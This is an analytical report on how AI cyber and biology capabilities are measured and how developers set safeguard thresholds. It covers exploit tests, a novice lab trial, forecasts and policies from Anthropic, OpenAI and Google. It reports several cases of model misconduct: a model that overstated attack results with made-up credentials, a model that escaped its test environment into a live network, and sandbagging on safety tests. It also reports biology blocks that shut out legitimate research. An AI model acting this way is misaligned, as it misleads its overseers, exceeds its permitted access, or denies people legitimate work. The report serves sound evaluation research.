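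Anthropic also estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it. That helps defenders, who can fix a flaw without exploiting it. It also means that the number of flaws a model finds is a poor estimate of how many attacks it can carry out.

Mythos Preview found far more flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 that the model identified in Firefox 150, part of a record 423 security fixes that April, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. These findings are much better evidence than 271 unchecked reports because Mozilla's developers fixed the flaws.

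It is less clear how dangerous the flaws were. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla's security notice credits Claude with only three catalogued vulnerabilities, and infers that many of the 271 were probably minor. But Mozilla often groups several bugs under one catalogue entry, so three entries could cover many serious flaws. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found all 271.

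Some of the flaws could let an attacker escape the sandbox, but Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the reports of these flaws assume the attacker has already taken over the process inside it. Opus 4.6's exploits worked inside the browser but could not escape the sandbox. To take over a user's computer, an attacker needs to do both, with exploits that work together on the same version of Firefox.

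Mythos Preview's V8 exploits in the tests by Lee and Brumley are incomplete in a similar way. They escaped V8's own sandbox, but Chrome puts a second sandbox around the whole process that runs V8, so an attacker would need another exploit to escape the second sandbox.

Developers fix flaws without waiting for a working exploit, and after the fix, an attack no longer works on up-to-date copies. We therefore can't tell from Mozilla's fixes how many of the 271 flaws would have led to real attacks. Users who haven't installed the update are still exposed, and the fix can show attackers where to look.

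### Reports that wasted curl's time

The 271 flaws were at least real. Many maintainers had spent the previous years dealing with well-written reports of flaws that did not exist. One of the best-known cases is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, believes people sent such reports for the money. The project paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, so people called every flaw they reported critical.

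LWN describes how Stenberg tried to stop them. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports altogether.

Each false report took little effort to write, but a maintainer had to study the code to disprove it. The reports were plausible, but their senders had apparently not tried to trigger the flaws they described. AI was not the only cause of the false reports, and it also helped people write good ones. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that by January, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

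Around March 2026, curl began to receive many high-quality reports instead. Better models are one likely reason. According to The Decoder, newer AI systems write and run a test case to confirm a suspected flaw before reporting it. This can help them discard many of their own mistakes, and it gives the maintainer a test case to run along with the report.

Ending the payments may also have helped, because it removed a reason to send careless reports just before their quality improved. curl's experience alone can't separate the two causes. Mozilla's suggests that the models did improve, since the same company went from finding 22 flaws there to 271 with a newer model, although the two projects may have differed in scale and method.

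### Attacks and accidents outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, describes it as the first large-scale campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. But according to the British accountancy body ICAEW, Anthropic admitted that Claude had sometimes overstated its results by making up usernames and passwords and presenting public information as stolen secrets.

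The attackers could quickly detect an invented password by trying to log in. Worthless documents are harder to recognise, because someone has to know what was already public. So, unlike a captured flag, what an attacker takes from a real system does not always prove that the attack worked. The attackers had to check what the model told them, which takes time and some expertise.

The campaign still shows that parts of a model's attack can work against organisations that had no role in a test, as do several accidents in 2026, when models from more than one developer entered real outside systems during security tests. The consultancy Booz Allen says that in July, in what it calls the Hugging Face incident, a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network.

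These accidents show that a model's exploits can work on live systems that nobody built or simplified for an evaluation. They can't provide a success rate, because failed attempts against outside systems may never be discovered. They also don't show how well a model would do against a network whose staff expected an attack.

Criminal attacks now provide more evidence of ordinary use. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined cheap models with tools that security testers had designed for legitimate work. One such tool was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

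The NCSC said none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new. AI let attackers search exhaustively, learn quickly from failures and work cheaply at scale, so they could find in minutes a forgotten access key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be harder to detect. It said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

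Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts were not yet seeing a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) mentions that Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. The two statements are compatible if attackers are mostly using AI to find old mistakes, such as an unprotected service, rather than to exploit new flaws. In that case, a test of writing difficult exploits measures an ability that most of today's attackers don't need.

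The NCSC sounded more alarmed after the Zero Energy result. It wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That post was a response to what the newest models could do in a test, while the November assessment described what attackers were already doing.

### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

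The main reason to think tests overstate the danger is that they lack defenders. None of AISI's three ranges had anyone responding to attacks, and the Firefox exploits worked only without the sandbox. Irregular's results suggest that models have improved less at evasion than at breaking in, which fits the NCSC's description of noisy attacks. A model that solves Zero Energy every time might often fail if defenders were watching.

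But an alarm only helps if somebody acts on it in time. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy took about 15 hours or less. If an attack like that began on a Friday evening and nobody looked at the alarms until Monday, the attacker would probably have finished. Many small organisations have no security staff, so for them a range without defenders is a fairly realistic test.

Tests may understate the danger because attackers can do things evaluators didn't. AISI acknowledges that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results on Zero Energy. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might recognise a dead end or supply information about the target.

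Booz Allen's test illustrates how much the supporting software matters. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos broke into a live network, but that a cheap piece of added software then closed the gap between it and the other models. Booz Allen argues that evaluators who test models alone "materially" understate the risk. It has a commercial interest in selling defences, but its ranking would have misled anyone who assumed that attackers would use the models without extra tools.

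Attackers can also choose among targets. Suppose an automated attack works against only one company in a hundred. Someone who tries it on 300 companies has about a 95% chance of breaking into at least one (1 − 0.99^300), but an evaluator who tested it on a single typical network would probably report a failure. Being able to choose targets helps criminals who will accept any victim more than it helps spies who want one particular company's secrets.

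Both readings can therefore be right about different targets. In both the ranges and the NCSC's reports, AI-run attacks work against poorly defended systems, and the tests may well understate the danger to those systems. They could overstate the danger to a well-run network whose staff respond quickly, but there is little public evidence either way.

An evaluator could measure the effect of defenders by running the same model many times on the same range, with a security team responding in half the runs. If the model succeeded in every undefended run but only a third of the defended ones, the difference would show how far a result like Zero Energy's overstates the danger to a company with such a team. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks, but Zero Energy has automatic protection and still nobody to respond.

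## Why do the methods disagree?

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in the laboratory. That summer, novices who could use o3 and similar models did no better at completing Active Site's core laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. Active Site had chosen its models partly for their scores on that test, according to Hong and colleagues. A large benefit seemed likely from the test scores, and most people who made a forecast expected one.

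### What forecasters expected

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

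The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and the biosecurity experts were in between. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the order stayed the same in more than three quarters of the samples the researchers redrew from the answers.

The virologists seem to have misjudged novices' ability more than the models' effect. Their main mistake was to think that almost a third of novices could do the work with a search engine. Going by the median forecasts, the virologists expected models to raise the completion rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double.

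The institute also asked how likely people were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. To count as major, the outbreak had to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results gave a median of 0.18%.

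Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 best forecasters it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Opinions also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers by then, and seeing them can produce agreement whether or not the answers are right.

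The forecasters also considered hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices with models succeeded and 5% of those without did, the median outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The forecasters' median estimates were originally that 27% of the group with models would succeed and that the risk was 0.3%. When they assumed a 25% success rate, their median estimate of the risk was higher, at 0.7%. The medians may come from different people, and the imaginary trial had a weaker internet group, but the forecasters probably didn't have a precise idea of how laboratory success translates into outbreaks.

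In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median risk of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. They raised it to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The later group gave a similar estimate given a trial in which half of all novices succeeded. The two surveys asked different people about different events, but experts seem to have given question tests a lot of weight.

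Parry and colleagues report that the median forecast for a real repeat was 7% success with models in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters did not yet know that wrong advice from the models had spoiled many of the novices' cloning attempts, a finding Rodriguez and colleagues reported in November 2026. Since newer models no longer make several of those mistakes, 7% may be too low.

### The same models, measured differently

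The two results can both be true because they make different comparisons. The question test compared a model with experts, and the trial compared novices who had a model with novices who didn't. A model can answer questions better than a virologist and still add little for someone who already has YouTube and eight weeks to practise.

The study of novices by Zhang and colleagues falls between the two because it used much the same models and included the same virology test. On that test, novices with models did worse than o3 alone but far better than novices with only the internet. Most of that advantage did not appear in Active Site's laboratory.

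The need for physical skill could explain some of the disagreement, since nobody in the study by Zhang and colleagues had to keep cells alive, but scores also fall in tests with no bench work and no novice. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at RAND. Many scored about 80% on plain questions about which software suits which biological job. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic project, and most could not operate the software consistently. Refusals lowered some of the scores, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse on the realistic questions. When models failed to operate the software, it was often because they made mistakes in handling data or in working without supervision.

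Other fields have similar gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports that in education and healthcare, systems with high test scores are often not reliably useful. Training for a test can even make a model less useful. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a model that always guesses, which raises its score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at supporting a doctor's decisions.

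The methods also differ in whether they measure typical or best performance. Active Site measured how often an ordinary novice succeeded, which takes many participants. One success may be enough to show the most a model can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that people should be allowed to step in when an agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a website's check for robots. A single success with that kind of help could be a useful early warning, but it wouldn't show how many people could repeat it.

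### Whole chains need every step

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* attributes part of the disagreement to the length of the task. Very few people finish all three core tasks, so one or two lucky participants can change the result.

This explains why completion was rare in both groups and why the comparison was so imprecise, but not why the models' advantage disappeared. A chain of tasks should make an advantage larger. If models made people 1.25 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, they would make people almost twice as likely to succeed at all three (1.25³ ≈ 1.95).

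But the tasks were not independent. An advantage on individual tasks can disappear over the full sequence if the extra successes go to people who then fail at another step. Most of the people who produced the virus with models failed at cloning, where the models often gave wrong advice. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the explanation, in which models helped with most steps but not with cloning, which everybody needed. Only four people in one group and five in the other finished, so the lack of an overall advantage could also be luck.

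### Who asks the questions

Biology tests supply clear, complete questions, while novices in a laboratory have to write their own. This may explain much of the difference between the two novice studies. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues were given an expert's question and the statements to choose from, and could put it to several models and compare the answers. Active Site's participants had a goal, an inventory and a bench, and had to work out what to ask. Mid-2025 models also performed much worse on poorly written prompts than 2026 models do, which is consistent with this explanation. Hong and colleagues suggest that expertise could explain why trained scientists who work with AI get better results, since they know what to ask and can discard a bad suggestion.

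More expertise does not always help, though. Lee and colleagues added biological detail to their prompts to imitate a more knowledgeable user. Performance improved on some tasks but not on others, and many models seemed to get worse on one task. The extra detail apparently had little to do with the mistakes the models made on that task.

A related explanation is that novices may be bad at elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort that draw out the best a model can do. The best evidence is that models alone often beat the novices using them, even though some of those novices had experience testing models or writing prompts. Active Site's participants also had little training with the models.

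In Active Site's trial, participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple rule that more use brings better results. The trial did not measure how well participants used the models, so it provides little evidence about whether more skilled use would help. Hong and colleagues conclude that question tests may overstate what models do for untrained people while their own trial understates what skilled users could achieve. Both could be true. A trial that gave some novices weeks of training with the models would show how much the training matters.

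Refusals do not explain the disagreement well. Active Site's models ran without the usual safety filters, and about 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

### How much could be chance

A trial this size could easily miss a modest benefit by chance, but chance can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts and the result. If the true completion rate with models had been 27%, as the median forecaster expected, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' estimate of 16%, the probability would have been about 0.4%.

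Forecasters may have been roughly right about the internet group, the novices with a search engine. If that group's true success rate was 12%, five or fewer of its 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time, so the low result may have been chance. But forecasters were wrong about how much mid-2025 models would add.

### Models that change faster than trials

Model progress can't explain the original disagreement, because o3 was tested on the questions and was also available in the trial. But it does limit how far the trial's results apply to today's models. Luca Righetti writes in his essay for METR that companies launched four leading models during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. The analysis of which advice had gone wrong came out in November 2026,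 more than 14 months after the trial ended.

A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the trial took four people more than a year of focused work. Righetti thinks future trials could be faster, because the team now knows how to run them. He proposes a trial about every six months, with question tests for each model in between. This assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad trial result, which it can't do for a model that people have already downloaded.

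Money is less of an obstacle to running trials than it seems. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti estimates that two question tests, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A question test can be rerun on every new model, but models overtake experts on most such tests within months, which makes the tests much less useful for ruling out danger. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap. Righetti considers skilled staff, particularly people who can organise such a study, scarcer than money.

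Active Site spent about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with the 800 or more people needed to reliably detect a doubling of the odds would cost roughly $10 million, though the total should be lower because some costs don't grow with the number of participants.

Righetti says researchers don't yet know whether trials overstate or understate what models would do in the real world. He suspects they understate it because participants were inexperienced with models and the models lacked tools built around them. But the ban on asking other people for help may have made the trials overstate it, since a real attacker without a model could post a question on a forum, and a model would then add less.

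### How the methods compare

The table summarises the main methods. Its last column gives the direction in which each tends to be wrong, though any single study can err the other way.

| Method | Who carries out the instructions | What counts as success | Cost | Speed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grading | Nobody | A high score without critical failures | Days of specialists' time | Days to weeks | Misses faults that appear only in use |
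| Question test | Nobody | An answer that matches the key | $0.4 million to $2.9 million to build | Fast to repeat | Overstates help to novices |
| Model grader | Nobody | Enough points on a rubric | Low per answer | Fast | Passes some protocols that experts would fail |
| Scientists at the bench | Experts or robots | The intended physical result | Staff, equipment and materials | A day or two per round at best | Overstates what a novice could do |
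| Novice trial | Novices | A sample that meets the target | $1.9 million | Eight weeks, or over a year with preparation | Understates newer models and skilled users |
| Running an exploit | A computer | An automatic check | About $200 per attempt on ExploitBench | Hours | Overstates danger to well-defended networks |

Software tests avoid most of the problems discussed here because no novice has to ask the right question or do lab work. They can still produce false passes when an agent satisfies the check without carrying out a real attack.

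### Do cheap measures predict success?

An easier measure would be good enough if it reliably predicted the results of a more demanding one. The most direct check of this comes from computational biology, where *scBench-Long* (2026) gave AI agents long analyses of data from individual cells. A program checked each final answer, and model graders separately scored the work against a rubric.

Of 1,068 runs, only 125 (11.7%) reached the right answer, but all but two of the 1,068 earned some points on the rubric. Of the 106 runs in the top tenth by rubric score, 47 (44%) reached the right answer, compared with about 8% of the rest.

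A high score made success much more likely, but more than half of the runs scoring in the top tenth still failed, and 78 of the 125 correct runs scored below that. A rubric like this is useful for deciding which protocols to try first, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many of them work. It could also mislead in close comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 earned a slightly higher average rubric score with one set of software tools but got more right answers with another.

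Most checks of quick measures don't involve carrying out the instructions. Jiang and colleagues, who built the protocol-writing system ProtoPilot, had three laboratory scientists rank the protocols of seven systems without knowing which system wrote which. Their ranking almost matched that of an automated rubric, with a rank correlation of 0.93, which is what two swaps between neighbouring systems would give. The rubric can therefore stand in for the scientists' opinions, but the scientists, like the rubric, judged the protocols without running them.

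There is less evidence from the wet lab. In OpenAI's experiment at Ginkgo, designs that another model had rated highly did not obviously do better than the rest. The UK AI Security Institute found that selected protocols worked, but it has not reported how low-scoring protocols perform. No published study appears to have compared several models' question-test scores with how much each model helps novices in the lab. Active Site's trial can't provide that comparison, because participants switched between models as they liked.

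Righetti wants regular trials partly to find out whether the question tests that developers run on each model still mean anything. If each trial tested a single model, two trials a year would take several years to show a convincing relationship between trial results and question-test scores. By then, models may have reached the top scores on today's question tests. Testing several models in each trial, with each participant assigned to one of them, would be quicker but would need far more people.

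## What do the results mean for biosecurity and cyber risk thresholds?

Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they usually choose its safeguards before any laboratory evidence about that model exists. Three of the largest developers have published policies specifying which abilities call for stronger safeguards. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. In September 2026, OpenAI was still using the definitions from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

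### The thresholds now in force

None of the three policies makes a single test decisive. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that indicate a model may have crossed one, but then applies "holistic judgment". Google expects "some level of subjective analysis". The results in the last column of the table would therefore fit each definition, but the companies haven't promised to act on them.

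| Threshold | Key words | Who gets the help | Threat | Evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Novices | Known | Novices complete whole laboratory projects far more often with the model |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Well-funded, trained teams | Novel | Such teams do as well with the model as with a leading specialist |
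| OpenAI, biology, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Novices | Known | As for CB-1 |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Mostly novel | Experts succeed at an untried, harmless equivalent, or the model runs the whole process |
| Google, CBRN level 1 | uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" | Not specified by skill | Not specified | Uplift in set scenarios, plus an estimate of the harm |
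| OpenAI, cyber, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Not specified | Either | Complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Nobody, since the model works alone | Novel | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many such systems |
| Google, cyber level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Not specified | Not specified | Uplift in attacks, plus an estimate of the harm |

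CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds also cover chemical weapons.

CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold for biology are nearly the same. Both concern people with a basic technical background. Most of the undergraduates in the Active Site trial had that background, so the trial tested roughly the people the thresholds cover, although on separate, simplified tasks.

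CB-2 concerns a very different user, such as Anthropic's example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would have to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from the design to the deployment of a weapon that could cause as much harm as COVID-19.

The policies also differ in what they compare the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Active Site's internet group, which had YouTube but no AI tools, is close to Google's baseline. Under these definitions, a developer can't show that its new model is below a threshold by pointing out that last year's model gives the same help.

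A developer's response can still depend on other companies' models. Google may be more willing to release a model if a rival's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements in such a case, but only if it says so publicly and keeps stronger protections than the rival. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic has promised to keep a minimum set of protections for its biological thresholds whatever its competitors do.

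Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold. A separate framework, which California law requires, covers cyber attacks and sorts models into tiers by ability.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A model "passes" a test here if it shows the dangerous ability. An evaluator needs a test that a dangerous model would be very unlikely to fail to rule danger out, and one that a harmless model would be very unlikely to pass to rule it in. OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", but few tests have both. High precision means that nearly all the models a test flags are dangerous, and high recall means that the test catches nearly all dangerous models.

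A question test can be very good at ruling out danger but poor at confirming it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and it takes a test that 99% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones would pass. Failing would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.2%, while passing would raise it only to 18%.

A novice trial like Active Site's has the opposite strengths. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, while a useless model would appear significantly helpful about 2.5% of the time. Suppose we call any model that doubles the odds dangerous, and start with a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. A significant benefit would raise that chance to about 62%, but a null result would lower it only to 7%. A null result from a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the effect would lower it to about 1%.

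Question tests could rule out danger while models scored poorly on them, because a model that can't work out in writing why an experiment failed is unlikely to guide a novice through one successfully. Once models outscored virologists, a high score could mean either that the model was dangerous or that it was good at tests. Expert grading can still help rule out danger when it finds critical failures.

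Ruling out danger also requires testing the model's full ability. OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse and treats their results as a lower limit on what attackers could achieve. It also watches for "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use. Evaluators can also underestimate a model by using weak testing methods. In a 2024 review of its own work, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers.

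Carrying out a model's instructions can help show that the model is dangerous. A working exploit shows that the model isn't harmless, provided the check is sound and the model hasn't copied the answer. A protocol that works for trained scientists is weaker evidence that novices could use the model to cause harm. For CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold, the most convincing evidence would be a large trial in which many more novices succeeded with the model than without it. No published trial has found this.

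### Why safeguards came before laboratory proof

By mid-2025, developers had lost their best quick method of ruling out danger, and results from the first large novice trial were still months away. Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards because they could no longer show that their models were harmless, rather than waiting for proof of danger.

Whether this was sensible depends on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. If L is the harm from leaving a dangerous model unprotected and c is the harm from restricting a harmless one, effective safeguards are worth having when the chance that the model is dangerous is above c / (c + L). That cut-off is about 1% if L is 100 times c, and about 9% if L is ten times c.

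In the example above, a null result from a trial like Active Site's left a 7% chance of danger. Someone who considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as needless restrictions should keep the safeguards, and someone who considers it ten times as bad should drop them, even if they agree completely about the trial. Two people who weigh the harms the same way could also disagree about safeguards if one of them started with an estimate other than the 10% I assumed.

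### Decisions in biology

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said only that it could not rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon. It relied on virology and biology tests, probing by experts, and trials in which people wrote plans for acquiring a weapon. In its expert-graded protocol trial, people using Opus 4 still averaged more than eight critical failures, so the evidence of danger was far from conclusive.

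Anthropic had started preparing earlier. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the new protections, but that the company expected its next models to be more likely to. The protections, known as ASL-3, include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and stronger security against model theft.

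OpenAI followed a similar path. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025, when it described the safeguards it was preparing. In July, while the novices in the Active Site trial were still doing lab work, OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a computer. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

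By 2026 Anthropic was treating CB-1 as the normal rating for a new model. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, says the model had probably crossed the threshold in April. It also says Anthropic's new policy put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on judging overall risk. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same CB-1 rating in July.

In September Anthropic (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the ASL-3 safeguards too, and said it was "treating" the model as if it had reached CB-1. The wording is careful because the rating is a decision about safeguards and doesn't require proof that a novice has succeeded. The evidence included automated tests, and on three related to CB-1, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 received the same rating. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, received it based on automated tests alone.

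Anthropic also used comparisons between models to decide that these cheaper models had not reached CB-2. Opus 5.5 had not reached it, and Sonnet 5.5 was less capable on most tests, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not either. This saves a lot of testing, but a wrong judgement about the strongest model carries over to the others. A weaker model can also be better at one particular skill. Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 beat two stronger models at predicting some properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

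### How close is the higher biological threshold?

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These conclusions are compatible because CB-2 requires the model to replace a leading specialist, and a model can be very useful to a team without doing that.

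Anthropic had also revised the definition of the threshold on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern". The new wording may be better, but a verdict of "not crossed" in June doesn't necessarily mean the same as one from the previous winter.

In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. For the Mythos models, it drew on automated tests and on expert-graded trials in which even the best plans had serious gaps. Its crop-protection exercise is evidence against that conclusion, because generalists with Mythos 5.1 did almost as well as specialists. The model looks like it is beginning to substitute for specialist expertise, but the exercise covered only the written design of a defence, while CB-2 covers the whole process of making and using a weapon.

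A closer test would give well-funded teams a difficult but harmless project and randomly assign each team either the model or a leading specialist. If the teams with the model did as well in the laboratory as those with a specialist, the model would be a substitute for that kind of expertise. Specialists are scarce and such projects can take months, so the trial would be small and slow.

In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. An early version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations to leave a sixfold margin for scaling up its models, but in the 2024 review Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. To leave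 a margin, Google sets "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before it becomes dangerous, but it has to guess how much ability a model will gain before the next assessment.

Anthropic's safeguards don't depend entirely on the CB-2 verdict. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Opus 5.5 also has broader biology restrictions than its CB-1 rating requires.

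### Decisions in cybersecurity

OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity was also a precaution. The company gave it to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish. The model reportedly scored 90% on CVE-Bench, which was too high to be reassuring, although faulty checks may have inflated the score.

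The first Critical rating began the same way but ended with much stronger evidence. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's actions and reasoning.

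By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had earned a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it might have seen the benchmark's flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, all in the same browser engine. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws.

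Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, one of which escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The tests gave OpenAI direct evidence of an ability it had been unable to rule out less than a month earlier, and no biological rating has had comparable support.

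The Critical definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems or new strategies for complete attacks, but the examples OpenAI published cover one browser, one operating system and one browser engine. They make it very plausible that Astra could attack many more, but concluding that it could is still a judgement. Outside testers also seem to disagree about what counts as hardened.

OpenAI also used judgement in its response. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and then decided its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

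### Do null results make the safeguards premature?

The Active Site trial gives critics of the biological safeguards a good argument. Developers restricted their models because of test scores, but when the trial later tested novices in a laboratory, models from that period did not measurably help them finish the work. The result also led some forecasters to lower their estimates of outbreak risk.

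The restrictions also hinder legitimate research. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which kept ordinary biologists from using its best public model for their work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced the blocks by about 85% in August but still barred sensitive work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Such a large reduction suggests that the original restrictions blocked a lot of harmless research.

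But the null result is weaker support for removing safeguards than it first appears. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success, and it tested models from mid-2025, which made mistakes that newer models often avoid.

Developers would be unfair to dismiss every null result on the grounds that a trial is out of date by the time its results are published, because then no trial could persuade them to loosen their safeguards. They could avoid this by saying in advance what result would change their minds. For example, a developer could promise to relax some restrictions if a trial large enough to detect a doubling of the odds found no benefit from its current model. None of the three policies contains such a promise.

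### Novices or experts?

Novice trials also provide little evidence about skilled attackers, who can repair a flawed protocol and so could benefit from a model that is useless to a beginner. But they may need less help. If they could already complete a project without the model, it might save them time without making success more likely.

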